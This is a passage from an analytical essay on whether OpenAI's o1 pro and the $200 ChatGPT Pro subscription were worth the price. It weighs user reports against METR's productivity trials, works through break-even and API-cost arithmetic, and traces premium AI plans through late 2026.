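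Hylak had been starting with a short question and adding details as the model asked for them, but o1 reasoned about the short question as written. He got better results from a long brief that covered what he had already tried, how his databases were structured, what his company did and exactly what he wanted back. By January he was using o1 every day for his most important questions, though he was still copying and pasting a lot. He found that it could write whole files almost without errors, but not an entire application, and that its prose read like a bland school report.

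His change of mind is a reason to give less weight to first-day opinions, both good and bad. Some early users were disappointed because they hadn't learned to use the model, and some were probably enthusiastic because their habits happened to suit it.

In the post, Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, says only that William's excited message summed up his own thoughts. His essay *Thresholds*, published the week after the launch, is more specific. After several days of extensive use, he thought that anyone who codes, works at the frontier of science or mathematics, or needs advanced legal and policy reasoning should at least try o1 pro for a month. He also thought that o1 was just as good for some uses, perhaps most. Much like Schulman, Ball attributed the models' strength to the availability of clear right answers. Yet the tasks on which o1 pro impressed him included simulating an economy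 under different AI policies and arguing how recent court cases should be decided. Most of these tasks have no answer key, so his assessment is useful as an informed opinion but is not a measurement.

The users' reports are least reliable about speed. METR, the nonprofit that had tested o1 before its release, later ran a randomized trial of AI coding tools, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For almost every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

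The trial tested other models, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor. It also didn't test Mowshowitz's advice, because he recommended o1 pro for problems on which a programmer is stuck, and these programmers knew their projects extremely well. That familiarity was one of the likely reasons for the slowdown. But the trial does show that experienced people can be wrong about whether a tool saves them time, even after weeks of using it. This is a reason to doubt Wrigley's belief that his new routine was significantly better than his old one. William's claim is more reliable, because he could see whether the rewritten file worked.

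A follow-up trial with 57 programmers began in August 2025 to measure the effect again. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for programmers who had been in the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, but both margins of error included no effect. METR considered both figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

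Self-reported gains from AI have become much larger. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent in early 2026 said AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public output of only two of them, and was confident that both were overstating the increase.

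By November 2026 METR was trying a study design that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. In its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making the same program run faster, each using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight with Opus 4.6. A similar comparison of o1 pro and Sonnet on a few hard bugs would have settled much of what users were arguing about in December 2024.

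## The $200 price

ChatGPT Pro cost ten times as much as ChatGPT Plus, the $20 plan that most paying users had. For $200 a month, OpenAI offered unlimited use of o1, the smaller o1-mini, GPT-4o and Advanced Voice (spoken conversation with the model), along with o1 pro mode. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s new Pro subscription will cost you $200 per month* mentions that Plus subscribers had had o1-preview and o1-mini since September. In December they also got the full o1, with usage limits. The extra $180 a month removed those limits, which matters to people who ask a lot of questions, and added pro mode for hard questions.

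The ten grants to medical researchers were worth $2,000 a month in total at list price. That is very little for research funding, though OpenAI planned to extend the grants to other regions and fields.

### Who should pay

Mowshowitz was glad that an expensive option existed. He thought the decision was easy at $20 a month. In his view, anyone who paid for no AI service was "a fool", and his newsletter's readers should probably be paying for both ChatGPT and Claude. He found Pro harder to judge because at $2,400 a year "we are plausibly talking real money". He thought the decision depended on how often someone has the kind of problem that o1 pro is unusually good at, and how much a solution is worth to them. He would have been very surprised if professional programmers weren't getting great value, since solving even a few tricky problems a month would already be "huge".

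Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the free version or the $20 plan would serve almost everyone best, and that Pro was for the small percentage of users who kept hitting limits or wanted more intelligence for truly difficult problems. Mowshowitz replied, "I think Altman is wrong?" He then offered a kinder reading, that Altman didn't want to be seen telling people to spend $200 a month when the $20 plan was already excellent.

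The two men disagree less than this suggests. ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users, so even 1% of them would be three million people, enough to include many programmers. Mowshowitz himself told readers without such problems that maybe they shouldn't pay. Nine days later, in *AI #95*, he wrote that he hadn't yet bought Pro, didn't have the type of queries that called for it, and rarely used o1.

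His readers were also doubtful. In an early poll, a majority thought the new product mostly wasn't worth the price, and only a small fraction thought it offered enough for ordinary users. In the same poll, 17% said they had already tried it. The post doesn't give the number of votes or any other figures.

A poll like this is a poor guide to the general public. In early 2025, The Information estimated that Pro was bringing in at least $25 million a month, according to The Decoder. At $200 each, that is 125,000 subscribers, or about 0.04% of ChatGPT's weekly users. The share of Mowshowitz's respondents who had tried Pro within days of its launch was about 400 times larger. Even among his readers, the poll is weak evidence about value, because 83% of respondents had never used Pro. If everyone who had tried it had thought it worth the money, the majority would still have said it wasn't. Separate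 results for people who had used it would have been more informative, although someone who has just spent $200 has a motive to approve of the purchase.

### A break-even calculation

Upgrading from Plus to Pro costs an extra $180 a month. For someone whose time is worth $100 an hour, Pro has to save 1.8 hours a month to cover that, or about five minutes per working day. At $25 an hour, it has to save 7.2 hours. By this calculation, which leaves out several things, Pro looks like an easy purchase for a well-paid programmer.

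The first is what would have happened without Pro. Sully, a programmer Mowshowitz quotes, later reported that o1 pro had fixed in 46 seconds a problem on which he had already spent three hours. Using o1 pro saved him only the additional time he would have spent on the problem, minus whatever time the ordinary o1 would have saved him if he had asked it instead. The three hours, worth $300 at the assumed rate, don't count as a saving because he had already spent them.

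Riley Goodside's impression was that pro mode raised the success rate on many problems from about half to 90%. At those rates, if attempts are independent and the user can recognise a right answer, o1 needs two attempts on average and o1 pro needs 1.1, so pro mode avoids about 0.9 failed attempts per problem. If each failed attempt wastes ten minutes of pasting, reading and testing, pro mode saves about nine minutes per problem, and the subscriber needs 12 such problems a month to break even. If a failure wastes half an hour, four problems are enough, which is close to Mowshowitz's "few tricky spots". If o1 tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems, retrying it is less useful, which could improve the case for Pro. On problems that o1 gets right the first time, Pro only makes the user wait longer.

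The value of an hour is another weak point. A freelancer can sell the time saved, but a salaried employee who finishes early may get nothing for it, so the employer should pay. People also estimate their savings badly, and an error as large as the one in METR's 2025 trial would far exceed a saving of five minutes a day.

For legal or medical questions, the value of Pro depends less on time saved than on what a wrong answer would cost.

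### Unlimited use at a flat fee

For the first three months, a subscription was the only way to get o1 pro. McKay Wrigley said in December that he would pay "a stupid sum of money" per million tokens for it. OpenAI added o1 to the API on 17 December 2024 and o1 pro in March 2025. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI platform*, gives o1 pro's price as $150 per million input tokens (what the user sends) and $600 per million output tokens (what the model writes). Crouse (2025), in *Have Some Spare Cash?*, lists $15 and $60 for o1, so o1 pro cost ten times as much.

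In the USAMO study, where o1 pro earned almost no marks, Petrov and colleagues paid $228.15 at these prices for 24 solutions to hard problems, or about $9.50 each. The $200 monthly subscription fee would have covered 21 such solutions, roughly one per working day. Few everyday questions need that much work. A short question that used 3,000 output tokens would cost about $1.80, so $200 would cover around 110 of them.

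This changes the advice for occasional users. Someone with three olympiad-sized problems a month could have solved them through the API for under $30, much less than the extra $180 for Pro. Programmers had less to gain from switching because they often need to send the model a lot of code. A question with 100,000 tokens of code attached costs $15 for the input alone, so 13 such questions cost nearly $200. Willison also points out that o1 pro was the first OpenAI model available only through the new Responses API, so it wouldn't work with tools that relied on the older interface.

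API prices include whatever profit OpenAI hoped to make, so they don't show what an answer cost the company. But they make it easier to believe Altman's statement in early January 2025: "we are currently losing money on openai pro subscriptions!" People were using the plan much more than OpenAI had expected. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says he’s losing money on OpenAI’s $200-per-month subscriptions*, adds that Altman had chosen the price himself and thought it would make money. If so, he can't have been steering people away in December from a plan he knew was unprofitable.

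A few heavy users can cause such a loss. Suppose each question costs OpenAI $2 to answer. Nine subscribers ask 50 questions a month, and a tenth asks 1,000. The first nine cost $100 each, and the tenth costs $2,000. The average cost is $290, so OpenAI loses an average of $90 per subscriber even though it makes money on nine of the ten.

Unlimited plans tend to attract people like the tenth subscriber, who have the most to gain and pay nothing extra for each question. Raising the price may not help much if it's mainly light users who leave. A company can instead limit use or charge for it, and Altman said OpenAI might consider usage-based pricing. o1 pro may not have caused all the losses, because Pro also included Sora, OpenAI's video generator.

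### Premium plans since

In June 2025 OpenAI replaced o1 pro with o3-pro. *OpenAI debuts o3-pro*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives its API price as $20 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens, 87% below o1 pro's. OpenAI cut o3's price to $2 and $8 at the same time, so o3-pro still cost ten times as much as o3. Human reviewers preferred o3-pro's answers to o3's in 63% to 67% of comparisons, depending on the subject, where 50% would mean no difference. That is a modest advantage for ten times the price, though a preference rate doesn't show how much better the preferred answers were. The highest rate was for personal writing, which Mowshowitz had not listed among o1's strengths.

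Ordinary models were also catching up with the older premium one. In the USAMO study, o3 did much better than o1 pro and cost about $1 per solution. Someone deciding in December 2024 whether to pay for a year of Pro could reasonably have waited instead, if their problems weren't urgent.

Other companies soon introduced expensive plans. Anthropic announced Claude Max in April 2025, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Offers $200 Monthly Chatbot Subscription* (2025) describes two versions, one at $100 with five times the usage of the company's $18 plan and one at $200 with twenty times. Anthropic said in its Japanese announcement, *Max planの紹介* (2025), that more access to Claude was the most common request from its most active users. Google and xAI introduced plans the same year at about $250 and $300 a month, respectively.

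Max mainly offered more usage, while much of ChatGPT Pro's appeal at launch had been a better model. OpenAI moved in the same direction in 2026, when it added a $100 version of Pro. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Pro?* listed five times the limits of Plus for $100 and twenty times for $200. At both companies, the $100 plan gave little or no bulk discount, but the $200 plan roughly halved the price per unit of use.

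About 35 million people, or 5% of weekly users, were paying for Plus or Pro in July 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information reports* (2025). Since then OpenAI has put more effort into cheaper plans, such as the $8 one described in its *Introducing ChatGPT Go*. The Information reported that OpenAI expected 112 million people to subscribe to Go and 9 million to Plus in 2026, while the number on Pro would double but stay below 1% of the total. That implies at most about 1.2 million Pro subscribers. Altman was right about what almost everyone would choose, but subscriber numbers don't show whether they chose well.

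The $200 plan still exists in late 2026. On 29 September, OpenAI launched a $500 plan and announced that the $200 one would soon include half as much use of Work and Codex, its tools for office tasks and programming, as Constantin (2026) reported in *A new renaissance of creativity*. After subscribers objected, OpenAI cancelled the cut a month later and said it was doubling the limits on every Pro plan, according to McNeal (2026) in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*. Many $200 subscribers got no increase. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* explains that those who already had the higher allowance kept it, and only those on the lower one got twice as much. The $500 plan adds a faster mode called Ultrafast, which uses up the allowance at eight times the standard rate.

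Little of the original promise of unlimited use is left. All three Pro plans have weekly limits on messages to GPT-6 Pro, the current equivalent of o1 pro. OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits* says that from December 2026, Plus, Pro and Business subscribers will have a single token allowance for ChatGPT and Codex, with only quick "Instant" chat exempt. *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* (Keverenge, 2026) points out that a long programming session could then leave less for research in ChatGPT. Subscribers who run out can buy credits for some features or wait for the allowance to reset.

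This is close to the usage-based pricing Altman was considering in January 2025, with a monthly fee on top. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many tokens each plan includes, so a prospective subscriber can't calculate how many hard questions $200 will buy.
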